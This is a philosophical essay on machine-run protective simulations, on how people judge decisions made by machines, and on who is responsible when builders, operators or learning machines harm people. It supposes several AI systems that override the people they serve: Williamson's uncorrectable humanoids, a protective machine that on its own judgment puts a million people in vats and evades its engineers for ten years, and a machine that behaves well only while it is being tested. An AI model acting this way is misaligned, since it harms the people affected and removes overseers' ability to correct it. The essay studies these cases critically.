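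Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the story, describes how far this protection goes. The humanoids won't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. They won't let her read novels either, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who find this frustrating.

Their inventor, Sledge, had seen a war destroy his planet. He designed the humanoids so that nobody could misuse them, then found that nobody could correct them either. He tries to destroy the central brain that controls them and fails. They operate on him too, and afterwards he says he is happy.

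The Prime Directive requires the humanoids to obey, which should have protected Underhill, but they guard him instead when the two duties conflict. They also have a rule, much like a lesser-evil justification, that lets them injure someone only to prevent a greater injury to another person. This rule doesn't restrain them, because they don't count taking away a man's livelihood as an injury, and they can treat his unhappiness with surgery.

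A simulation would suit the humanoids well. In a vat, Underhill could drive through red lights and his wife could use sharp knives without getting hurt, and far fewer people would need operations. A machine told to guard people from harm could therefore favor putting them in vats over supervising them in the physical world, even on a healthy planet where nobody needed rescuing.

Williamson chose how his story ends, so it is not evidence of what real machines would do. A current language model could easily explain that people who ask for protection still want to cook. But a machine can represent what people meant without acting on it, and Sledge would have been wrong to make his machines impossible to correct even if they had understood people perfectly.

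### What kindness could mean in a machine

Whether the humanoids are benevolent depends on what an intention is. On some accounts, intending something requires consciousness, so a machine could intend a woman's good only if it were aware of her, and perhaps only if it would feel something when she suffered. Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* quotes Kenneth Himma on "inner subjective experience like that of pain" in its review of what scholars have thought a machine needs to make moral decisions. If benevolence requires anything like this, a machine without experiences can't be benevolent, even if it helps people.

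On other accounts, a machine has an intention if attributing a goal to it explains what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind, using the example of a chess computer, whose moves we can best predict by assuming that it wants to win. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Bigman and Gray also cite, emphasise interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, none of which obviously requires feelings. On these accounts, a machine is benevolent if the best explanation of its behaviour, including its responses to unexpected events, is that its goal is people's good.

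People deciding whether to enter a simulation need to know what the machine will do. They can predict that from its goals whether or not it is conscious, so they don't have to settle this dispute. Consciousness matters more to how they should feel about the machine afterwards. A woman saved by a machine without experiences may have nobody to thank except its builders. The dispute could also affect permissibility if McMahan is right that a bad intention can make an act wrong, since a machine with no intentions could not act wrongly in that way. Proving that the machine was kind would still not justify the simulation, just as proving that human simulators were kind would not justify theirs.

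It can also be hard to tell which goal a machine has. The table compares three machines that might run a protective simulation.

| Situation | Goal: as many living bodies as possible | Goal: survival of the species | Goal: the lives people would choose for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air is deadly and nobody objects | Keeps everyone connected | Keeps everyone connected | Keeps everyone connected |
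| A competent adult asks to be disconnected and die | Refuses | Agrees if it can spare her | Agrees, after checking that she means it |
| People want fewer children | Interferes | Interferes if numbers fall too far | Accepts their decision |
| The air recovers, but life outside is slightly riskier | Keeps everyone connected | Releases some people and keeps a reserve | Opens the vats for anyone who wants to leave |

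All three machines do the same thing in the first situation, so if nobody asked to leave, the inhabitants could not tell from a thousand years of excellent care which machine they had. They could learn more by reading the program, if they understood it, or by staging an emergency to see what the machine did. But a clever machine might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

A machine that really felt affection for people would not necessarily be safer. Williamson thought the emotional force of his story came from his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother, terrified of the surroundings, kept him in a crib too long. He felt overprotected by people he loved and so couldn't hate. A conscious machine that loved the inhabitants this way could be very reluctant to open the vats.

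### A separate universe for each person

The machine in the table's last column has to give people the lives they would choose, but people may choose incompatible things. Suppose three inhabitants vote on the climate of their simulation. Ann ranks warm first, then mild, then cold. Ben ranks mild first, then cold, then warm, and Cara ranks cold first, then warm, then mild. Two of them prefer warm to mild, two prefer mild to cold, and two prefer cold to warm, so whichever climate the machine provides, a majority would prefer another.

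In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) proposed a way around such conflicts. He divides the problem of getting a machine to act on human values into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes somebody will solve the first part and sets the third aside. He doubts that anyone can combine everybody's values without sacrificing some people's interests, so he suggests not combining them.

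Instead, a superintelligent machine would give each person her own simulated universe and keep adjusting it to what she would want on reflection. Ann could be warm while Cara was cold. A universe could contain danger and hardship if its owner wanted them. She could be a queen or a slave in it, or undo something she regretted. The other characters would have no minds. The owner could be a software copy of a person, or a living person whose body robots looked after, which would make her an inhabitant in the sense used so far. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable to make her "forget" that she was in a simulation, so that she didn't suffer from feeling that nothing outside her own mind was real.

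People might have to state their wishes precisely while the technology is still poor at matching them. Yampolskiy quotes a wish for immortality that a volunteer project drafted in 2006. It specifies how fast the wisher should heal, how many days of illness she may have in a year, and what she must say five times if she wants to die. He still considers the wish far from foolproof.

He concedes several other weaknesses:

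- People with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes, or the outside.
- Something has to run the outside and share out resources between the universes, and he sees the superintelligence that would do this as another area of concern.
- Living in a "fake" world might affect people's psychology and well-being, even if they couldn't tell that it was fake.
- Measures of how satisfied people are with their universes would be hard to design and easy to abuse.

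Yampolskiy would also let people visit one another's universes, or share one if they agreed on a set of values. He admits that a shared universe would suit each person less well, and recommends a "divorce" option. In his proposal, solitary simulations are the default, whereas Vasiliou's scientists put everyone in the same world and leave them to get along.

He claims that separate universes would be better for everyone except people who want others' values to be less well served. This exception is too narrow. Suppose a mother wants her grown-up son to visit, and he wants to be left alone. In a shared simulation they might settle on alternate Sundays. In separate universes, he gets his solitude and she gets a perfect imitation of him, which isn't what she wanted. If the machine has made her forget that she is in a simulation, she will never complain, but that wouldn't show that it had satisfied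 her. Most of Pryor's acquaintances, who would put up with cockroaches to have real friends, would have the same objection.

Separate universes therefore remove conflicts between people who want different surroundings, but not between people who want something from each other. Conflicts over resources would also remain. If Ben wants a galaxy simulated atom by atom and Ann wants a cottage, somebody has to decide how much computing power each gets.

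Yampolskiy counts it as an advantage that if the machine running one universe fails, the damage is limited to that universe. This does benefit humanity as a whole, but a living woman in the failed universe would be trapped there, with no neighbour to notice that anything was wrong. Unlike people in a shared simulation, a woman who is alone and has forgotten that there is an outside cannot compare what she sees with others, organise, or elect someone to hold a key. She therefore depends on the machine even more than Vasiliou's inhabitants do.

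The proposal is also poorly suited to a rescue, because its purpose is to give people what they want, not to save them from dying. The lesser-evil justification therefore doesn't apply, and each person would have to agree to enter. Yampolskiy doesn't say where children would come from. If everyone lived alone, the machine would have to produce babies from stored cells and give each one an imitation mother. Letting families share a universe would be much kinder, but parents and children would then have to compromise over things like the weather.

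### How people judge humans and machines

Psychologists have tested whether people react differently to the same decision when a machine makes it. In 2018, Bigman and Gray reported nine studies, mostly of people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In one scenario, a car has hit a child and damaged his spinal cord. An operation could save him from permanent paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Some participants read that a doctor decided to operate, and others read that a computer decided to. The child died in one study and recovered in another. Participants then rated how permissible it was for the doctor or the computer to make the decision, from 1 to 5.

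| Decision | People recruited | Human's average rating | Machine's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Operating on Jason, who dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operating on Jason, who recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A military drone strike, with good and bad outcomes combined | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 |

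The machine was rated lower every time, even after it had saved Jason from paralysis. These ratings measured who should decide, not whether operating was right, so they bear on the question of authority. Participants' belief that machines think and feel less than humans partly explained the difference. But giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it claim emotions hardly changed its rating (2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat-voiced version). So a simulator would probably not win people over just by sounding sympathetic.

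A higher success rate made people more willing to choose the computer in some conditions. When they had to choose between the doctor and the computer, and both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when separate groups each rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. In another study of 100 people, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor advised by the computer.

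César Hidalgo and colleagues made similar comparisons for their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, giving different groups the same scenario with either a human or a machine as the actor. They concluded that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by the outcome. If that is right, the public might forgive careful scientists who misread the air but not a machine that made the same mistake. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) presents evidence that perceived agency and experience, the two aspects of mind that Bigman and Gray measured, help explain these differences.

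More recent work suggests that people object less to a machine that applies rules than to one that makes moral decisions. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that had either an AI or a human executive check their ethical standards. In a study of 299 people, an AI in this role at a bank scored 5.24 out of 7 for appropriateness and willingness to bank there, while a human scored 4.21. Participants suspected the human of ulterior motives more than the AI (4.36 against 3.02). In a study of 259 people about athletic shoes, the difference in willingness to buy was much smaller, 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the human. By contrast, Bigman and Gray's participants preferred the human when the machine would make the moral decision itself.

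The two studies suggest that people view machines more favourably when they carry out decisions than when they make them, although the studies asked different questions. The inhabitants might prefer a machine to a human crew for opening the vats once the sensors had shown clean air for a year, because the machine would have no desire to stay warm. But the participants knew that the executives' pay depended on profits, so they were comparing the machine with people who had a reason to cheat, and a machine's owner may have such reasons too.

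*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that is closer to the interpreter. A user gave an AI system a harmless goal, and the system chose harmful means that caused financial losses. The 50 participants judged the AI more severely than the user and thought it better able to foresee the result, with average ratings of 67.9 and 38.1. This does not show that they would judge a human assistant more leniently, because the user and the AI did different things.

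Studies differ on how people assign blame between humans and machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies of driving. In one, people blamed an automated driver less than a human when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. In the other, they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome if the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people punished selfish decisions equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human, although they considered those who followed human advice less responsible.

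*Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, a 2020 article from the Psychology of Technology Institute, discusses research by Michael Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey orders for the sake of a patient's autonomy. If the result holds, people might approve of a machine that opened a woman's vat at her request against its builders' orders, but disapprove of a nurse who did the same.

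These findings describe people's attitudes, which do not settle who ought to run a simulation. The participants may have had good reasons for preferring the doctor, such as being able to question him, or they may have been prejudiced against computers. Their suspicion of executives doesn't show that executives behave worse, and Nyilasy and colleagues stress that they studied only what people infer. It would also be odd if a machine's right to decide depended on whether people saw its success rate next to a doctor's or on its own.

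People's attitudes towards the machine still matter in a rescue, because someone who distrusts it may refuse the vat and suffocate. If there is time, a human doctor who has checked the machine's readings should offer the vat and explain which parts of the plan the machine decided on its own.

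## Who answers when people build and run it

Suppose a man takes the doctor's advice and lets her connect him to a vat. Ten years later the air pump fails and he suffers brain damage. A technician had fitted a seal with a flaw that he couldn't have seen. By the time an inspector came round, the seal had visibly cracked, but she signed the pump off without opening it. The operator on duty that night did everything right, and the organisation that runs the vats employs the only nurses. If the man's daughter asks who is responsible, she could be asking about any of four things:

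- *Causation*: whose actions helped to bring the harm about? The technician's did, although he made no mistake.
- *Duty of care*: whose job was it to keep her father safe? It was the inspector's and the operator's.
- *Blame*: who did wrong without a good excuse? Only the inspector did.
- *Repair*: who owes him treatment, compensation or at least an explanation? The organisation does, and perhaps the inspector.

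A person can cause a death without deserving blame for it. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, imagines tying innocent people to trolley tracks so that you can save five of them only by diverting the trolley and killing one. You directly cause the death, but he is to blame for it. A person can also deserve blame for a harm she didn't cause. Cutter and Swenson (2025), in *The Omission Theodicy*, describe a parent who doesn't get her child easily available medical treatment. She didn't make the child ill, but she is to blame because she had a duty of care.

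Someone can also have a duty to repair harm without having done anything wrong. In Feinberg's well-known example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Nobody would blame him, but he should pay the owner for the furniture.

The table applies the four senses to the people involved in a protective simulation.

| Party | What they caused | Duty of care | Blame | Repair |
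|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who ruined the planet | The danger that made the vats necessary | To everyone who needed the air | Yes, if they knew or should have known, and could have stopped | Yes, while they or their money last |
| The builders | Life in the vats, and whatever their program does to people | To everyone they connect, and to those born inside | Only for carelessness or needless harm | Yes, for avoidable harm and for honest mistakes |
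| Later operators | Only what they do themselves | To everyone now inside | Not for the original design, but for neglecting it | For their own faults, and for debts that come with the job |
| The inhabitants | What they do to one another | To their children and others who depend on them | For their own wrongs | To the people they harm |

### Culprits who are long dead

In Vasiliou's story, the people who promoted SUVs are long dead by the time anyone asks what to do about the vats. They may deserve all the blame for the state of the planet, but nobody can make them apologise or pay compensation, and blaming them won't keep the vats working. The operators still owe care to the people in the vats, just as a lifeguard owes care to a swimmer he didn't push in.

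When the scientists start building, though, some of the people who caused the danger may still be alive. Some of the scientists may have contributed to it themselves, for example by driving SUVs. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer allowed for rescues that are permissible but optional, but this one would hardly be optional for people who had helped to create the danger, just as someone who pushes a man into a river owes it to him to pull him out.

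No single driver's exhaust made a noticeable difference to the air, so it is hard to say how much of the damage any one driver caused. It is easier to compare how much blame people deserve. A manufacturer who hid his measurements of the ozone layer deserves far more than a nurse who had no other way to get to work. If he dies and leaves a fortune, the scientists have a good claim to spend it on vats. His heirs are not guilty of what he did, but they inherited money that he should have used to repair the damage.

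The same goes for the people born inside the simulation. Crummett considers the theory that God sends disease and disaster to punish humanity for the sins of the first human beings, and objects that much of the punishment falls on creatures incapable of doing wrong. Anyone who thinks people in the simulation deserve a hard life for driving SUVs has to answer the same objection, because a baby born there in the 300th year has never driven one.

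### Who answers for suffering inside

In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) recalls the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which he says killed about 12,000 people. No human was to blame, so God seemed to be the only guilty party. Theologians call such suffering *natural evil*, as opposed to the *moral evil* that people freely choose to do. The *problem of evil* is the question of how an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could allow either.

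An earthquake in a simulation happens because somebody programmed it. The philosopher Barry Dainton, in *Natural evil*, uses this to defend God. He suggests that our own world may be a simulation, in which case its designers are at fault for its diseases, just as the designers of the *Grand Theft Auto* video games are at fault for the violence in them. He includes simulations that feed experiences to living human brains, as Vasiliou's does. A reader can reject the theology and doubt that we live in a simulation, but still accept that people who choose the rules of a world are responsible for the foreseeable effects of those rules on its inhabitants.

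Crummett suggests that the makers of our world might have been malicious or merely reckless. For example, they might not have realised that simulated people would be conscious, although they must have known there was some chance of it. Vasiliou's scientists lack even this weak excuse, because they have met the people they are connecting.

Facal argues that the problem of evil applies to anyone who makes a world. Simulators would know nearly everything that happened in their world and could change nearly all of it, so if people there suffer pointlessly, the simulators must not care enough to stop it. (He concludes that we probably don't live in a simulation, since a civilisation cooperative enough to build one would probably care about the people in it.) The scientists only partly fit his description, because their computing power is limited and they have much more control over the program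 than over the bodies in the vats.

The inhabitants can therefore be ill in two ways. A woman's real body can develop a tumour in its vat. The scientists didn't cause it, but like a hospital, they have a duty to look for it, treat it and tell her about it. She can also have a tumour in her simulated body, and that one exists only because of the program. She might feel well while the real tumour grows, or spend months in treatment for a disease her real body doesn't have.

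Dainton points out that elephants have twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans have one, and he asks whether an all-powerful God couldn't have protected humans equally well. The scientists may have no way to give a million people an elephant's genes, which excuses them for the real tumours but not for the simulated ones.

### Whether a world without pain would work

Bostrom suggests, in partial defence of the machines in the film, that their world is arguably "better than no world at all". But he adds that the machines could have made a world with much more happiness, wisdom and love.

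In *The Matrix*, Agent Smith says the machines first built a perfect world in which nobody suffered, but people would not accept it and "entire crops were lost". He believes that human beings define their reality through misery. If he is right, the builders have a strong defence for including suffering, because a simulated world that people's minds reject will not save them.

But Smith guards the simulation, so he has a motive to defend the suffering in it. By his account, the machines built a world without suffering, then replaced it with a copy of the late twentieth century. He doesn't mention any attempt at a world with failed exams, bad weather and broken engagements but no children with leukaemia. Builders who say that people need to suffer should first find out how little suffering is enough.

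A different defence is that a world like ours can't function without disasters. Crummett doubts that the Earth could sustain life without them, given the actual laws of nature. For example, the movements of the Earth's crust that cause earthquakes also help to keep temperatures stable. He also finds it unimaginable that evolution could produce only animals that are immune to disease and ageing. These doubts are reasonable for a planet, but the builders of a simulation can set the temperature directly and don't need evolution to produce animals.

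The builders have a better excuse for earthquakes if they simulate physics in full detail, because earthquakes then follow from the same rules as everything else. If they remove the earthquakes by hand, geologists inside will notice that the rocks don't behave as they should. This is a problem only if the builders are hiding something, since otherwise a teacher can explain it. Even if they leave the physics alone, the builders decide how the world starts. Dainton wonders whether carefully chosen initial conditions could lead to far less suffering under the same laws, and the builders could at least put the cities far from the faults.

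Some theologians hold that a painless world would be worse than ours, because people become brave, patient and compassionate by facing hardship. They call this *soul-building*, and Dainton allows that even an unsimulated world made by God might contain some natural evil for this purpose. This is a fair defence of milder hardships, but Cutter and Swenson object that suffering doesn't seem to go to the people who would grow from it. The real world doesn't match challenges to people's abilities as a well-designed video game does, and a baby who dies of leukaemia has learned nothing. The objection is awkward for theologians, who have to explain the world as it is, but worse for the scientists, because they could have designed their world more like the game.

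Pain also warns people of injury, so removing it entirely could be dangerous. Cutter and Swenson imagine aliens who manage without it. They either feel delight when they escape an injury and only less pleasure when they don't, or pull away by reflex and feel nothing. A human brain might not adapt to either. But the machine controls the signals each brain receives from its simulated body, so the builders could keep pain as a warning and shorten it. A burn could hurt just long enough to make a cook drop the pan, instead of for three weeks.

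The inhabitants may disagree about how far to go. If they vote to keep avalanches because skiing would be dull without them, they share responsibility for the next one. A skier who voted for avalanches can hardly complain to the operators if one buries him, but a child in the village below could still complain, having had no vote.

### Builders who say they only let it happen

The builders might argue that they never gave anybody leukaemia, because the disease came with the Earth's biology, which they copied into the program to save time. This defence relies on the distinction between *doing* harm and *allowing* it. Most people think it is worse to poison a man than to fail to save him from somebody else's poison.

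The distinction doesn't help the builders much, because they actively copied the disease. They resemble a landlord who installs a second-hand heater he knows is leaking gas. Their hurry may excuse them on the night the air fails, but it doesn't excuse leaving the disease in the program for the next forty years.

An operator who takes over later and finds leukaemia in the program really has only allowed it. Cutter and Swenson's *theodicy*, an explanation of why God might permit evil, depends on people being able to deserve blame for allowing harm too. They suggest that natural evils happen because free creatures could have prevented them and culpably didn't. In one version, God appoints angels to look after the Earth and steer evolution away from parasites and the crueller predators, but they abandon the job. In another, aliens who have never known serious pain discover how badly life could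 turn out on other planets. They could send expeditions to guide it, but decide not to, partly because of the expense.

Many readers will doubt that the aliens had a duty to cross the galaxy to spare strangers toothache. The angels are easier to blame, because they had been given the Earth to look after. The operators are more like the angels, because they are in charge of people who can't reach the controls. They deserve less blame than the builders for the existence of the disease, but they have just as much reason to get rid of it.

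How quickly operators should act depends on the risk. Deleting a disease might take an afternoon, or it might crash a program that a million lives depend on. An operator who never looks into it is neglecting the inhabitants, but spending a year testing the change isn't neglect if the operator tells them why.

### What the inhabitants do to one another

If a man inside the simulation stabs his neighbour, he may try to shift responsibility onto the people who run it. He could say he didn't know where he was, or that the knife wasn't real. In *Artificial Ethics*, an essay in the Warner Bros. collection, the moral philosopher Julia Driver considers whether people in the Matrix can do wrong at all.

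She notes that people generally don't hold someone responsible for what he does while he is insane and out of touch with reality. But she thinks people in the Matrix are different, because they choose voluntarily and believe what any reasonable person would believe in their position. They are like people who make decisions after someone has lied to them. A lie can excuse a man for consequences that it hid from him. If someone tells him that a gun holds only blanks and he kills a person with it, the death may not be his fault. But the lie about the vats hid nothing that mattered to the stabbing, since the attacker knew that knives can hurt and kill people. In the version with the goggles, nobody has lied to him.

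As for the knife, Driver thinks that an act is wrong only if it has bad effects, or at least a realistic prospect of them. Suppose wearing fur is wrong. Someone in the Matrix who buys what he takes to be a fur coat does nothing wrong if no animal ever suffered for it. But if the program contains animals that really feel pain, and one died for the coat, he has done harm. Driver cites Kant for the opposing view that the will is what matters. She replies that people would then be guilty of whatever they decided to do in their dreams. But she agrees with Henry David Thoreau that a harmless act can still show something bad about a person's character.

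On her view, the stabbing is plainly wrong. The neighbour's pain is real, and if the simulation works like the film's, he also dies in his vat.

Cases with artificial people are more difficult. Suppose one shopkeeper in ten is a program without a mind, and a robber happens to shoot one of these. He has killed nobody, but when he fired, there was a 90% chance that he was shooting a person, so the act had more than a realistic prospect of bad effects. If the programs do have minds, Driver thinks they have the same moral standing as human beings, and the robber has killed someone whether or not the victim had a body in a vat.

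People could also make the opposite mistake and take a real person for a program. A boy might push a passer-by off a bridge for fun because he is sure, wrongly, that she is only a program. He deserves some blame for not checking, but so do the builders if they made people and programs impossible to tell apart when they could have marked every program, for example with a blue hat.

Blaming the builders doesn't mean blaming the inhabitants any less. Suppose the builders could have prevented people who died in the simulation from also dying in the vat, but didn't, for no good reason. If one inhabitant stabs another to death, the attacker is still a murderer, and the builders are also responsible for the death, just as a hospital would be if it carelessly let a stabbed man bleed to death in its waiting room.

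Bostrom mentions that the makers of a simulation might reward or punish the people in it for their conduct. Operators of a protective simulation should leave this to the inhabitants, who can have their own police and courts. The operators could still help by giving a court the machine's record of who held the knife in a stabbing, under rules the inhabitants had approved. If the operators don't see a murder because the inhabitants have voted for privacy and the machine keeps no such record, the operators aren't to blame for it.

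### What later operators inherit

If people keep running the machine from a sealed station, most of them will have been born long after the builders died. A woman who grows up there may never have chosen the job, and she deserves no blame for the vats or for anything the builders put in the program. But if she is one of only a few people who can keep a million others alive, she can't just leave, in the same way that a man who is handed a baby by a stranger can't just walk away. She may resign once someone competent has taken over.

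Her most obvious duty is maintenance. Cutter and Swenson remark that things that need looking after decay by default when nobody does it. In an invented example, one vat in a thousand develops a dangerous fault each year. In a simulation of a million people, that makes 1,000 faults a year, or nearly three a day. A good crew repairs 99% of them in time, and ten people die each year. A lazier crew repairs 95%, and fifty die. Over a thirty-year term, 1,200 more people die under the lazier crew, although it does nothing to any of them.

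The inhabitants might never find out, because the program can disguise what happens in the vats. Driver observes in a footnote that a woman in the Matrix who sees a truck run over her husband is right that he is dead but wrong about how he died. Operators could hide a failed pump by letting the death appear inside the simulation as a heart attack, and the family would never ask about the pump. The operators therefore have a duty to record the real cause of every death and tell the relatives.

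They should also record who agreed to enter and who refused, what the air sensors showed, and every change to the program. Without these records, nobody can repair old wrongs. Suppose the builders connected a man on the night of the disaster and then found his written refusal. Twenty years later, a new operator finds it. She did not wrong him, but she now controls the simulation and represents the organisation that did, so she owes him an apology, an explanation and the choice he should have had at the start. The inhabitants should also keep copies of the records, so that no operator can quietly remove evidence of a refusal like his.

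When she retires, she has to be honest with her successor about which pumps are unreliable, which mistakes nobody has yet admitted, why people are in the vats, and what would have to change for their stay to end. She also has to tell him how the tools could be misused. A control that shortens the pain of a burn could presumably lengthen it, and Saad thinks designers and users of research simulations are apt to underestimate such double uses.

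What she tells him also affects who deserves blame later. Cutter and Swenson point out that a five-year-old in charge of a nuclear arsenal would not have a very valuable kind of responsibility, even if the child did no damage, because she wouldn't understand what was at stake. An operator who has never learned what a switch does is in a similar position. If he turns off a thousand air pumps by mistake, he causes the deaths, but most of the blame belongs to the predecessor who knew about the switch and didn't tell him. He has no such excuse if she left him a manual and he didn't read it. Working side by side for a year would be safer than a manual, since he could ask questions and she could check that he understood.

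If the scientists have no successors to train, the last one alive should give the inhabitants the records, the manual, and a list of everything the machine does badly.

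## Who answers when a machine decides

The last scientist can list only the faults she knows about. If the machine keeps learning after her death, it may do things nobody could have listed.

Suppose a government installs a machine to run its hospitals, ambulances and emergency shelters, and instructs it to protect human lives. The machine learns from experience and does the job very well for eleven years. Then the air gets worse. Shelters would keep people safe, but the machine calculates that vats would be safer, and one night it connects a million people to a simulated world. The few engineers it missed take ten years to regain control. If a minister had ordered this, he would be on trial, but no one ordered it. A woman who went to bed at thirty climbs out of her vat at forty, barely able to stand, and wants to know who did this to her.

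### How the gap arises

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which someone seemingly should answer but no one can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Sparrow developed it in *Killer Robots* (2007) for weapons that choose their own targets. Put together and applied to the woman in the vat, their argument runs like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
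2. The people who made and installed the machine could neither foresee nor control its decision to use vats, because it reached that decision through what it had learned in use.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame, because nobody can punish it.
4. No one else took part in the decision.
5. So no one deserves blame for it.

Matthias starts from ordinary objects. If a man uses a candle properly and it burns his house down, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The man is in control of the candle because its instructions, written or understood, describe what it will do. No one can write such instructions for a machine that keeps changing. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not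 have predicted this or found it by inspecting the elevator's neural network, which stores what it has learned as numerical weights rather than readable rules. The delay isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Blaming its programmers, he argues, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, but if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer who sends it does not control the choice. That leaves the aircraft itself, but Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or send shocks through its damage sensors. None of this would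 count as punishment unless the robot's suffering moved people as human suffering does, so that they would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent.

Matthias thinks people cannot do without learning machines, so morality and the law will have to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that nobody should send autonomous weapons to war, because we owe even our enemies someone who can answer for their deaths.

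Sparrow's conclusion doesn't easily apply to a rescue. People who are about to suffocate have little reason to refuse a vat just because nobody would be to blame for a fault in it, much as a drowning man wouldn't refuse a rope for that reason. But nobody was suffocating when the government installed its machine, so the government had plenty of time to ask who would be responsible if something went wrong.

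### Blame for letting the machine loose

The engineers could have foreseen that a learning machine with such a broad instruction might do something drastic that they hadn't thought of. If they gave it factories and a million people's medical care anyway, with no reliable way to stop it, they may deserve blame for that, even though they could not have foreseen the vats.

Matthias allows in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". Blame for selling an elevator is different from blame for a particular half-hour's delay, but it may matter more to the woman, because she would learn that somebody acted badly, and how. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) takes responsibility gaps seriously but denies that unpredictability alone excuses the people who make and operate a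 machine.

How much blame they deserve depends partly on the risk they took. If the engineers estimate a one in a thousand chance each year that the machine will do something drastic to the whole population, the chance over thirty years is about 3%. Such figures help us judge whether it was reckless to install the machine, though Matthias is right that they don't show who is responsible when an error happens. He thinks they are no help in assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators run almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. But a 3% chance that an executive misses a meeting hardly matters, whereas a 3% chance that a million people lose ten years is as bad, on average, as the certainty that 30,000 people will. The government might still defend the risk if the machine saved enough lives in the meantime, but not if the same machine would have saved as many without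 the power to connect anyone to anything.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control but too young to bear responsibility. He says that when these children kill civilians, nobody is responsible. This comparison seems to help his opponents. Most people would blame a man who gave a ten-year-old a rifle, even if he couldn't predict whom the child would shoot. Sparrow could reply that they blame him for arming the child, not for the killing. But if the man were on trial, a dead villager's family would probably feel that someone was answering for the death.

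Sometimes nobody would be to blame. The engineers might have tested the machine for years, limited what it could build, and let outsiders try to break it, and it might still have found a way round the limits that none of them had imagined. In other cases, someone would be only slightly to blame. An engineer who skipped an afternoon of tests that might have revealed the problem would deserve a reprimand, whereas a minister who knowingly ordered the vats would deserve prison. Even together, the small faults of everyone involved may not add up to the blame that one person would have deserved for doing the same thing deliberately. List describes the gap roughly this way, as a shortfall that can exist even where several people are partly to blame.

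### Answering without fault

Even engineers who did nothing wrong could not decently tell the woman that the vats had nothing to do with them. Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) explains why, using the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would blame the driver if he shrugged it off as bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver is *answerable* for the death, meaning that the parents may demand an explanation and he has to give one. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

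By this standard, the woman has too many people to question. They include the engineers who designed the learning program, the officials who chose the instruction, the inspector who approved the machine and perhaps the manager whose factory supplied the tanks. Kiener holds that even a small contribution is enough to make someone answerable, and that other people's contributions don't cancel it. An engineer whose backup program would have done the same thing is not answerable if the backup never ran. He therefore describes the problem as an abundance of responsibility, not a gap.

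The woman might find so many answers frustrating. Kiener accepts that a blameless person's answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and failed. She could hear forty such apologies and still not know why the machine chose vats over shelters. The makers therefore need to ensure in advance that there will be more to tell her. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a machine's sensor readings and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators could then try to reconstruct how the machine got from protecting lives to filling vats, though even a complete record might be very hard to understand.

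The engineers owe more than an explanation. Kiener adopts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that when someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who could not take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow. Engineers who failed to keep the woman free should help her walk again and make sure the machine isn't holding anyone else.

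In October 2026, an Australian hearing called on OpenAI to answer for one of its agents, which had accessed files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The case shows that people can demand that a company explain what its system did, but it doesn't show that anyone there deserved blame, or who would have answered if the company no longer existed.

Kiener's view is compatible with the conclusion that nobody deserves blame, but it makes that conclusion much less alarming.

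### Paying, and promising to pay

The woman also needs money. Under *strict liability*, the owner or operator of something dangerous pays for the harm it causes, even after taking every precaution. List suggests using this rule for machines that are not responsible agents, as some countries apply it to food. The rule gives owners a reason to make their machines safe and to insure against the remaining risk.

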